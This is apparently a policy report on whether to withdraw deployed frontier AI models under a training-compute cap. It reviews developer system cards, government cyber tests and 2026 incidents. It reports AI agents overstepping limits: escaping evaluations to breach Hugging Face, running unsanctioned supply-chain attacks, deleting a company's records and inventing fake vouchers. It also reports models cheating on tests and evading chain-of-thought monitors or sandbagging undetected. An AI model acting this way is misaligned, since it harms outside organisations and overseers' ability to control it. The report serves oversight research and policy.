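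Scher and colleagues give no figure for how much automation of AI development counts as substantial. Their concern is that faster progress in algorithms would make up for limits on hardware, so acceleration is a better measure than the share of work automated. By that measure, AI development does not yet appear to be substantially automated, although a quarter of the work seems a substantial share. This is consistent with Barnett's view that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous, though that view predates Anthropic's index.

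The premise therefore still holds, but with a much smaller margin than in 2025. If Claude's share kept rising at close to the recent pace, it would pass half within months. States negotiating a cap would then have to decide on controls for existing models at the same time, which Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid. They explain in the conference version of their paper that the agreement is meant to stop progress before anyone creates a system capable of automating AI research. An agreement reached too late to do that would need different rules.

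Even then, withdrawing models from public service would be an odd remedy, since the research that Anthropic's index measures happens inside the company. To reduce this risk, a government would have to restrict what developers do with their own models, for example by placing inspectors in their offices or limiting the chips available for such work. Closing the public service as well would make sense only if outside groups were using it for the same kind of research and nobody could reliably detect them. Scher and colleagues are unsure how hard such detection would be. Many companies already monitor inference for signs of attempts to make biological weapons, but it is unclear whether this monitoring is comprehensive.

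The condition about catastrophe applies to misuse as well as to research. Finding out whether a deployed model can give decisive help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon requires testing that model, because the number of operations used to train it cannot establish this.

### Whether an exemption entrenches the leading companies

Competitors may object that exempting existing models is unfair. When a cap took effect, a few companies would own models above it, and nobody else could train one. The cap would protect their products from competition, and the companies that had trained the largest models in the years before the agreement would profit most.

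The lower the cap, the longer the advantage would last. To match Grok-3 under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a newcomer would need methods about 460 times as efficient as those used to train Grok-3. If efficiency tripled each year, that would take about five and a half years from when Grok-3 was trained, and longer if states enforced restrictions on research. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, the newcomer could immediately train a model with twice Grok-3's training compute. The objection is therefore serious only if the cap is low, at least for models of Grok-3's size.

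The effect between countries is less clear. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and expects better data and algorithms to keep improving AI under a training cap. China could then narrow the gap, while American developers could not use larger training runs to extend it. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the costs of their agreement. The United States might therefore keep the leading models it had when the cap took effect but still lose its advantage over the following years.

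The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the agreement, wants members to deny advanced chips to countries that stay out. Without large numbers of these chips, it argues, those countries could neither train frontier models in a reasonable time nor run existing ones at a competitive cost. Members would get access to shared computing clusters for beneficial uses. The advantage members get from keeping existing models is thus partly deliberate, since it gives countries a reason to join.

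Withdrawing the models would be a poor answer to the complaint. It would remove the leaders' advantage by depriving everyone of the product, including the small companies that build on it, whether or not the models were dangerous. It would also affect developers unevenly, because downloaded copies of open-weight models would stay in use. Companies that had kept their weights private would lose their products, while those that had published them would keep their users. American negotiators would notice that the companies losing their products were mostly American.

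States could address the unfairness more directly by requiring the owners of above-cap models to sell access on equal terms, or by sharing the benefits with countries that have no such models. Scholefield and colleagues consider benefit-sharing and trade the most promising incentives for joining an agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that an unequal agreement can last for decades, even if some countries stay out or leave. It let five states keep their nuclear weapons and forbade the rest to acquire any, and it still has 191 parties. North Korea left, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all four built nuclear weapons.

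### Why the Washington Naval Treaty scrapped existing ships

Arms control provides the best historical argument for withdrawing existing models. Countries scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty, and in the 1991 START treaty the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits that required each to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads. Since these governments gave up weapons they had already paid for, a compute cap that leaves every existing model in place may seem strange.

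The Washington treaty and START limited what a state could hold, so a navy with too many ships had to scrap some to comply. A compute cap instead limits training, and a developer complies by not training above the cap. Having trained a larger model before the cap took effect is not a breach.

Scher and colleagues cite a closer parallel, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground tests of nuclear weapons with yields above 150 kilotons. The treaty was meant to hinder the development of larger warheads, and it did not oblige either side to dismantle the large ones it had. A training cap similarly makes the next, more powerful generation of models harder to develop and leaves existing models to other agreements.

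States could still choose the Washington approach, but they would have to write a different rule that limited which models anyone may deploy or possess. Miotti and Wasil's treaty contains such a rule. To follow the naval precedent closely, states would also list each model by name, as the Washington treaty did with ships. Governments would then not have to argue over compute estimates. Negotiators would also have to say which models they meant to shut down and defend each choice before signing.

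Withdrawing existing AI models is harder to defend than scrapping battleships was. How much a battleship threatens a rival depends mainly on the size of the rival's own fleet, so when both sides scrap ships together, each saves money and neither is less secure. Some risks from AI models work the same way, such as their use in espionage or war between states, but others don't depend on what rivals have. A model that could help a criminal attack a hospital would be just as dangerous to the hospital if every country had an equal number of such models. Switching off a model that could not help the criminal would not make the hospital safer. For risks of this kind, the case for withdrawal has to rest on evidence about the model.

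## Reading the developers' own risk determinations

Evidence about a model usually comes first from its developer, because nobody else has tested the model for as long or with as much access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have a written framework for severe risks, and each major release comes with a system card or model card, a document of test results and safety judgments. Anthropic's recent cards run to more than 200 pages. A reader who takes one phrase out of context, such as "meets the Critical threshold", can easily misjudge how dangerous the model is to the public.

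### How a test result becomes a release decision

The developer first tests what the model can do and compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its own policy requires stronger safeguards. It then puts those safeguards in place and judges the residual risk, the risk that remains with those safeguards working.

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released on 1 September 2026, followed this sequence for biological weapons. The relevant threshold, CB-1, is the ability to significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that testers measured several scores on a "helpful-only" version that lacked the usual training to refuse, since refusals can hide an ability. On two long virology tasks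 the model scored 0.81 and 0.87; Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. On virology questions with images it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. It did much worse at designing DNA fragments that would get past screening by companies that make DNA to order, meeting all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens.

Anthropic concluded that the model may cross CB-1 and treats it as if it does. Its safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, exemptions for vetted users only, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and protection of the weights against theft. With these in place, Anthropic judges the catastrophic risk to be "low, but still not negligible".

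A developer that reports a model has crossed a threshold is thus describing what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. The developer can release the model the same week without contradicting itself. Whether the release was wise depends on the safeguards, so a government considering withdrawal should focus mainly on evaluating them.

### One model released under two sets of safeguards

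Since risk depends on safeguards as well as ability, a developer can make two different release decisions about the same weights, as Anthropic did in June 2026 with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes additional classifiers on Fable 5 that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, building frontier AI models, and distillation. When one triggers in the app, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the app notifies the user. When software connects to Fable 5 directly, the request fails unless the customer has arranged a fallback. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on the blocked subjects and about as well as Mythos 5 on everything else.

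The hardest judgment about this pair concerned a higher threshold, CB-2. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace one of the few specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. In one exercise, Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled at using language models and asked each pair to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant-disease specialist outperformed all three pairs that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the pairs finished in 16 hours. Anthropic still decided that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, because it was weak at generating open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors. The company said this judgment was "much less clear" than for earlier models, and conceded that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly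 help well-resourced attackers.

A government judging Fable 5 would have to consider the abilities reported for Mythos 5, the stronger version, because anyone who defeats Fable's classifiers or steals the weights has that version. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that tried hard could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights, though it sees no sign that such states are prioritizing this. Closing the public service would not prevent such a theft.

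The difference between the two versions also changes over time. Fable 5.1 blocks most of what Fable 5 blocked, but it lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities. A safety judgment about a service goes out of date when its safeguards change, so reviewers need to know which safeguards are on today.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets High and Critical thresholds for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if, given only a goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it "cannot rule out" this level for Astra, which was then unreleased. It paused internal work on the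 model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security controls.

By 1 September, OpenAI was sure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two undisclosed flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

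OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later because it judged the model's safeguards sufficient against two dangers. The first is misuse by criminals. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, so OpenAI also uses classifiers, sets stricter limits for suspicious accounts, and withholds the most advanced cyber features from ordinary users. It gave those features first to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more people who defend computer systems through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. The safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

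The other danger is that the model attacks something without anyone asking it to. The main safeguard is training, and the evidence for it is good but limited. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and planted a shortcut through systems they were not supposed to touch. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to take the shortcut in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. As a second layer, automated monitors check Astra's actions and chain of thought (the text a model writes while working through a problem) and stop tasks that look unauthorised.

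That second layer has become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI notes that these results come largely from tests in which it told Astra to hide its behavior, and that Astra breaks restrictions less often than Sol overall.

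This weakens two parts of the determination. OpenAI's judgment of residual risk relies partly on monitoring, which protects less against a model that can evade it. And if a model can fail a test on purpose without anyone noticing, a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. The second problem hardly affects Astra's cybersecurity rating, because Astra scored so high, but it matters more for any threshold that a developer says a model has not reached, such as CB-2. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is also among the most capable models it has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

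### Why Anthropic raised its misalignment rating

Anthropic separately rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developer and users do not want. It rated this risk "very low" for Fable 5 in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, refers to that rating and reports no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk "low rather than very low".

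Anthropic attributes the September model's higher risk rating to its own reduced certainty after disclosures about how its models had behaved during cybersecurity tests, rather than to worse behavior by the new model. It had already raised the rating in its August Risk Report, which assessed together all of its models that existed on 15 July. These included Fable 5, so Anthropic had become less confident about a model it had already released. Opus 5's assessment had relied on Fable 5's "very low" rating only three weeks before the August report appeared, so the doubts about Fable 5's assessment also applied to Opus 5's. Anthropic released a more capable model eighteen days after publishing the higher rating.

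A step from "very low" to "low" is hard to interpret because the published ratings are words without probabilities. The summary of the June card originally listed Fable 5's alignment risk as "low" while the body listed it as "very low", and Anthropic took 16 days to correct the summary. Reviewers can learn more from the reason for a change in rating than from the rating itself.

### Two models held back from the public

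Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works similarly. Its February 2025 version calls the thresholds critical capability levels. If a model reaches one for misuse, the company must write a safety case (an argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable), and a corporate governance body must approve the safety case before general release. On 30 September 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, but for the time being withheld it from everyone except a limited group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

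Two days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its task and its authorisation, or for how it reported its work to the user (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The decision was not based on a capability threshold.

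| Model and month in 2026 | Developer's finding about the model | Developer's judgment of the risk | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Treated as CB-1; not CB-2, but "much less clear" | Misalignment "very low"; new chemical or biological weapons "low", with significant uncertainty | Fable 5 to everyone; Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Not more capable overall than Fable 5 | No new alignment concerns beyond Fable 5's "very low" | General |
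| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September | Treated as CB-1; not CB-2, with some uncertainty | Misalignment "low" | Fable 5.1 to everyone; Mythos 5.1 to vetted users |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Critical in cybersecurity | Safeguards sufficient for release | General, with advanced cyber features restricted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Problems with scope, authorisation and reporting | Below the bar for release | None |
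| Gemini 4 Argon, September | Google's most powerful model | Safety concerns | Limited group |

GPT-6 Astra, the model with the most alarming label, went on general release. Its later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was kept from general release even though it had no new threshold finding. Choosing models for withdrawal by capability findings alone would miss the problem that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

### What the frameworks require after release

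*Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a commentary on the company's 2024 rewrite, quotes a clause about deployed models from the original 2023 policy. If a deployed model turned out to be more capable than tests had shown, Anthropic would stop supplying it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Anthropic expected that it would rarely have to withdraw the model from existing customers, because it had set the thresholds with a safety margin.

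Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, had a section called "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling" for models that needed stronger safeguards than the company could supply at once. Anthropic would try interim measures first. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold for the stronger safeguards. This gave the policy a usable trigger for withdrawal, although Anthropic itself decided whether the trigger had occurred.

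In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The old policy had committed the company to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that the company cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. In April, according to its own history of the policy, Anthropic added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, though this does not require it to pause.

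If a model reaches CB-1, Anthropic's current policy is to maintain or improve its existing protections. At CB-2, the company would apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use and share warnings with policymakers. The policy's recommendation for the whole industry is stricter at both levels, since developers should make a "strong argument" that their models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. If a developer could no longer make that argument about a deployed model, withdrawal would seem to follow, but that conclusion does not appear in the policy's table of thresholds and safeguards.

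OpenAI says the Critical level requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. To repair or restrict a service after release, it has monitors that can halt a task and a team on call around the clock to deal with new jailbreaks. Google's 2025 framework provides for updating the safety case after release and allows for updating the safeguards too. None of these measures commits a company to withdrawing a model at a stated point.

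A government that wants such a commitment will have to write it, and Anthropic's abandoned clauses would be a sensible place to start. Anthropic's argument against acting alone is much weaker for states that have agreed on a cap, because they can apply the same rule to every developer under their jurisdiction.

### Whether a new model has to meet a higher standard than an old one

GPT-6.1 Astra did not meet OpenAI's bar, but GPT-6 Astra stayed in service and OpenAI extended its use. On 29 September, the day after confirming the decision on GPT-6.1, OpenAI added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra system card (OpenAI, 2026) about "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra.

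OpenAI may still have applied the same standard to both models, because GPT-6.1 may have been worse at staying within its limits. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", a tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult, and GPT-6.1 was less lazy than its predecessors. A model that tries harder to finish a job may also be more likely to exceed its instructions. Without comparable scores for the two models, outsiders cannot check whether GPT-6.1 was worse. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, supported the halt but noted that the published information does not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

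GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence. The test with the planted shortcuts did not exist when OpenAI released Sol. When OpenAI published Sol's poor result, it announced stronger safeguards for Astra but no change to Sol's availability. In OpenAI's defence, the 56% figure describes Sol without its production safeguards, which the company believes would have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face. Even so, OpenAI would be very unlikely to launch a new flagship with that result in the autumn of 2026. Developers add tests after each incident, but an older model can stay in service based on the tests it passed at launch.

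Some difference is reasonable, because people depend on a model in service and its record of use is evidence that a new model doesn't have. But the difference should be deliberate. A government could require every above-cap model to take its developer's current release tests, and ask the developer to justify keeping any model that fails. This would not be a great burden, given that OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Astra on updated alignment tests less than three weeks after its release.

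### How much weight the determinations can bear

The companies that make these judgments earn money from the models, so their reassurances deserve less weight than their admissions. Even an admission can benefit a company, since warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises its ability. The most credible statements are those that embarrass the developer or hurt its interests. Examples include OpenAI's report that Astra is harder to monitor and a disclosure in Anthropic's August Risk Report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing much that it did not have to, presuming that it isn't omitting the worst.

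The disclosure about contractors also shows how a risk determination can be wrong even when the developer has judged the model correctly. Anthropic's conclusions about biological risk depend on the classifiers, which did not run for one group of people for eleven months. Nobody outside the company could have discovered this from a system card. A government that relies on system cards needs the power to check whether the safeguards are running.

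Precautionary classification makes the labels harder to compare. "Treated as CB-1" means that Anthropic could not confidently say the model was below the threshold, whereas OpenAI found in September that Astra had reached Critical. Anthropic's label is weaker evidence of ability, although both appear in headlines as crossed thresholds. Once the matching safeguards exist, a developer also gives up little by applying a label as a precaution. Anthropic acknowledges that in such cases it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold. A government considering withdrawal would want that discussion, because it needs to know what would happen if the safeguards failed.

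Developers can also change the thresholds. Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Fable 5 and found that the model fell short of it. Anthropic said the revision was meant to follow the real danger more closely, and it may well do that. But a threshold the company introduced in March 2025 covered models that could "substantially uplift" weapons development by moderately resourced state programmes, and its description of Mythos 5 as able to significantly help well-resourced attackers comes close to that wording. The revision probably had little effect on the release, because Anthropic restricted the model's biology abilities anyway. But a revision like this could matter a great deal under a law that ordered withdrawal whenever a developer declared a threshold crossed, so such a law should fix the threshold in its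 own text.

Outsiders can check the reasoning to some extent. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, received unpublished material to review part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had argued in the report that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR objected to the argument, so the conclusion could still be right. According to Anthropic, METR's later tests of Mythos 5.1 were consistent with the company's rating of "low".

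Readers without such access can check less. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the card is in places more reassuring than its evidence allows. According to the critique, the "very low" rating for misalignment depends on behavioural measures that may not capture what they are supposed to, the model may recognise when it is being tested, and the AI judges are very similar to the model they assess. The critique does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. In its risk update for Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic reported errors in its own procedures. It thought they posed no significant danger at that model's level of ability but would be unacceptable with more capable models. Anthropic removed some of the update's text from the public version to prevent misuse and protect commercial secrets.

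The determinations are most useful for finding out what a model can do. When a developer reports that its model can break into a hardened browser, a government has little reason to doubt it. The developer's judgment that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level needs independent evidence, because the developer both designs the safeguards and decides how much risk is acceptable.

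## Checking those determinations against outside tests, trials and incidents

Outside evidence about frontier models comes from government testers, a randomised trial in biology, and incidents in which a model attacked a real organisation. Much of it is alarming, but headlines usually name only the model. Before counting a result for or against withdrawal, a reviewer needs to know which version of the model produced it, which safeguards were on, and whether the public could have used that version.

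### The version testers examine and the version people use

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, usually tests hacking ability with the developer's cyber classifiers off, to see the most a model can do. The results therefore don't measure how dangerous the public service is.

An unprotected version can still reach people who might misuse it. The UK science department, DSIT, announced in December 2025 that every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that generates such jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. People can also gain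 access without a jailbreak. Unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a contractor, according to a summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026).

Tests with the classifiers off are therefore relevant to a public model, but how relevant they are depends on how hard the model's safeguards are to defeat, which these tests don't measure.

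This problem doesn't arise with open-weight models, because users can run them without the developer's filters. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published findings on several. In its 2025 evaluation, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. CAISI's results apply to versions that anyone can run, but those models are less capable than the ones that worry governments most.

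### Simulated attacks on company networks

AISI's best-known test is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The testers give the model access to the network and tell it to attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by AISI in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

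Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance. The later version also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no model had managed it before.

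The simulated company had no staff defending its network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI promised harder tests.

The hardest cyber range so far is Zero Energy, a network with several layers of protection and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. If the attempts were independent, its true success rate under the same conditions is unlikely to be below about 78%. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had spent five months building the network and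 had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The conditions again favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards and one of Windows's protections, and no security team was watching the network. A configuration error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended, though without any passwords. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves.

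Irregular, a private evaluator, got more mixed results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It tested Astra on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at three levels of difficulty, but most medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any at the top level. Astra also found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, some in widely used software.

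These results broadly support OpenAI's own finding that Astra is dangerously good at hacking. None of them shows how much the public version would help an attacker, which is the part of OpenAI's determination that most needs checking. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, after the Zero Energy results, OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version has stricter safeguards against high-risk requests.

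### Attacks that the testers did not ask for

In the network tests, the models did what AISI told them to do. AISI also tested whether models would attack targets outside the exercise they were given. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how AISI gave a pre-release version of Astra a cybersecurity exercise and used other language models to simulate everything around it, so no attack could reach a real system. The cyber classifiers were again off.

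Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people install, in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

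These figures seem to contradict OpenAI's own. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The instructions may explain the difference. According to further AISI figures that Socket cites from OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 simulations (12%) when the instructions gave no rule about the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they prohibited its use. Astra may be better than Sol at obeying a clear prohibition and worse when there is none. If so, the risk to customers depends a good deal on how carefully they write the instructions. Even with a prohibition, a rate of 0.4% is still high for an agent that performs thousands of tasks.

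AISI had already seen such behaviour outside a simulation. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, giving them internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%).

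Most of the actions occurred in one episode, in which a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's volunteer maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, although other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. According to OpenAI, the prompt named several systems as out of bounds but did not explain how agents could use the internet. AISI also stressed that nobody can buy these models in the configuration it tested, and that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

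The episode was extreme, but breaking the rules of a test is common. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations at least some of the time. AISI defines cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

### A randomised trial of novices in a biology laboratory

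There is much less outside evidence about biological weapons. In the main trial, published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly divided 153 novices into a group that could use language models and a group that had only the internet, and asked both to do laboratory tasks related to building a virus. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without. If the groups were about equal in size, that means four people compared with five, which is too few to show that the models either helped or hindered.

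The researchers also pooled results across the individual tasks. They estimated that people with a model were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as people without one, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models reducing the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubling it.

The trial used models from mid-2025, which is its greatest limitation for a decision in late 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several generations of stronger models, and no comparable trial of a 2026 model appears to exist. The participants were also novices, so the trial has little bearing on CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for models that could help well-funded teams of specialists.

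Other official statements sound more worrying but rest on different kinds of evidence. DSIT announced in December 2025 that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reported that several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That is weaker than showing that the models would help. A government deciding whether to withdraw current models over biological risk would therefore have to rely mainly on the developers' own tests, without a direct measurement of how much the models help novices.

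### Incidents of misuse and incidents of unauthorised action

Incidents have one advantage over tests, which is that they happen in real conditions rather than simulated ones. They fall into two groups that call for different remedies. In cases of misuse, a person uses a deployed model for a harmful purpose. In cases of unauthorised action, an agent attacks something its operators never meant it to touch.

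The clearest case of misuse is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-backed group that used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. The attackers got past the commercial product's ordinary safeguards by deceiving the model about the purpose of the work. Anthropic closed their accounts. It disclosed further misuse in September 2026.

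Press reports also describe an attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions in late November 2026 as AI-powered. Millions of benefit claimants still could not use many of its online services on the fifth day, according to TRT Haber. The government had not said who was responsible, and the reports do not name a model. Until someone identifies the model, the attack is a reason for concern about AI-assisted hacking in general, but not evidence against any particular model.

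Most of the unauthorised actions became public in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

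Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents. It missed a fourth, and Anthropic later widened the search to 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious. According to Anthropic, in each exercise the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but an error had left the connection open, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards used in the released versions. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. In another, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and deleted some of the company's records.

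Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches by their models. AISI's post on Astra lists the Meta case, in which a model hacked another company during testing, alongside the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed non-public files. Help Net Security counts the case among the incidents in which AI systems acted without permission during testing. On that account, it was a containment failure at OpenAI with no customer involved, although the headline facts would also fit a criminal using ChatGPT.

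### Which of these a withdrawal would have prevented

| Incident | Model | Safeguards | Could the public use that version? | Would ending public access have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude, through Claude Code | On, but evaded | Yes | Yes, unless the attackers had switched to another model |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI agents | Production safeguards off | No | No |
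| Four breaches disclosed by Anthropic, 2026 | Early Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model | Cyber safeguards off | No | No |
| AISI's July tests, 2026 | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber classifiers off | No | No |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | OpenAI agent | Not established | Probably not | Probably not |
| Attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

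Of the incidents with an identified cause, only the espionage campaign depended on a public service. The others happened on computers belonging to developers or testers, who would still have had the models after a withdrawal. Closing every public chatbot in June 2026, for example, would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack in July. Anthropic ran all four of its exercises as part of its pre-release checks.

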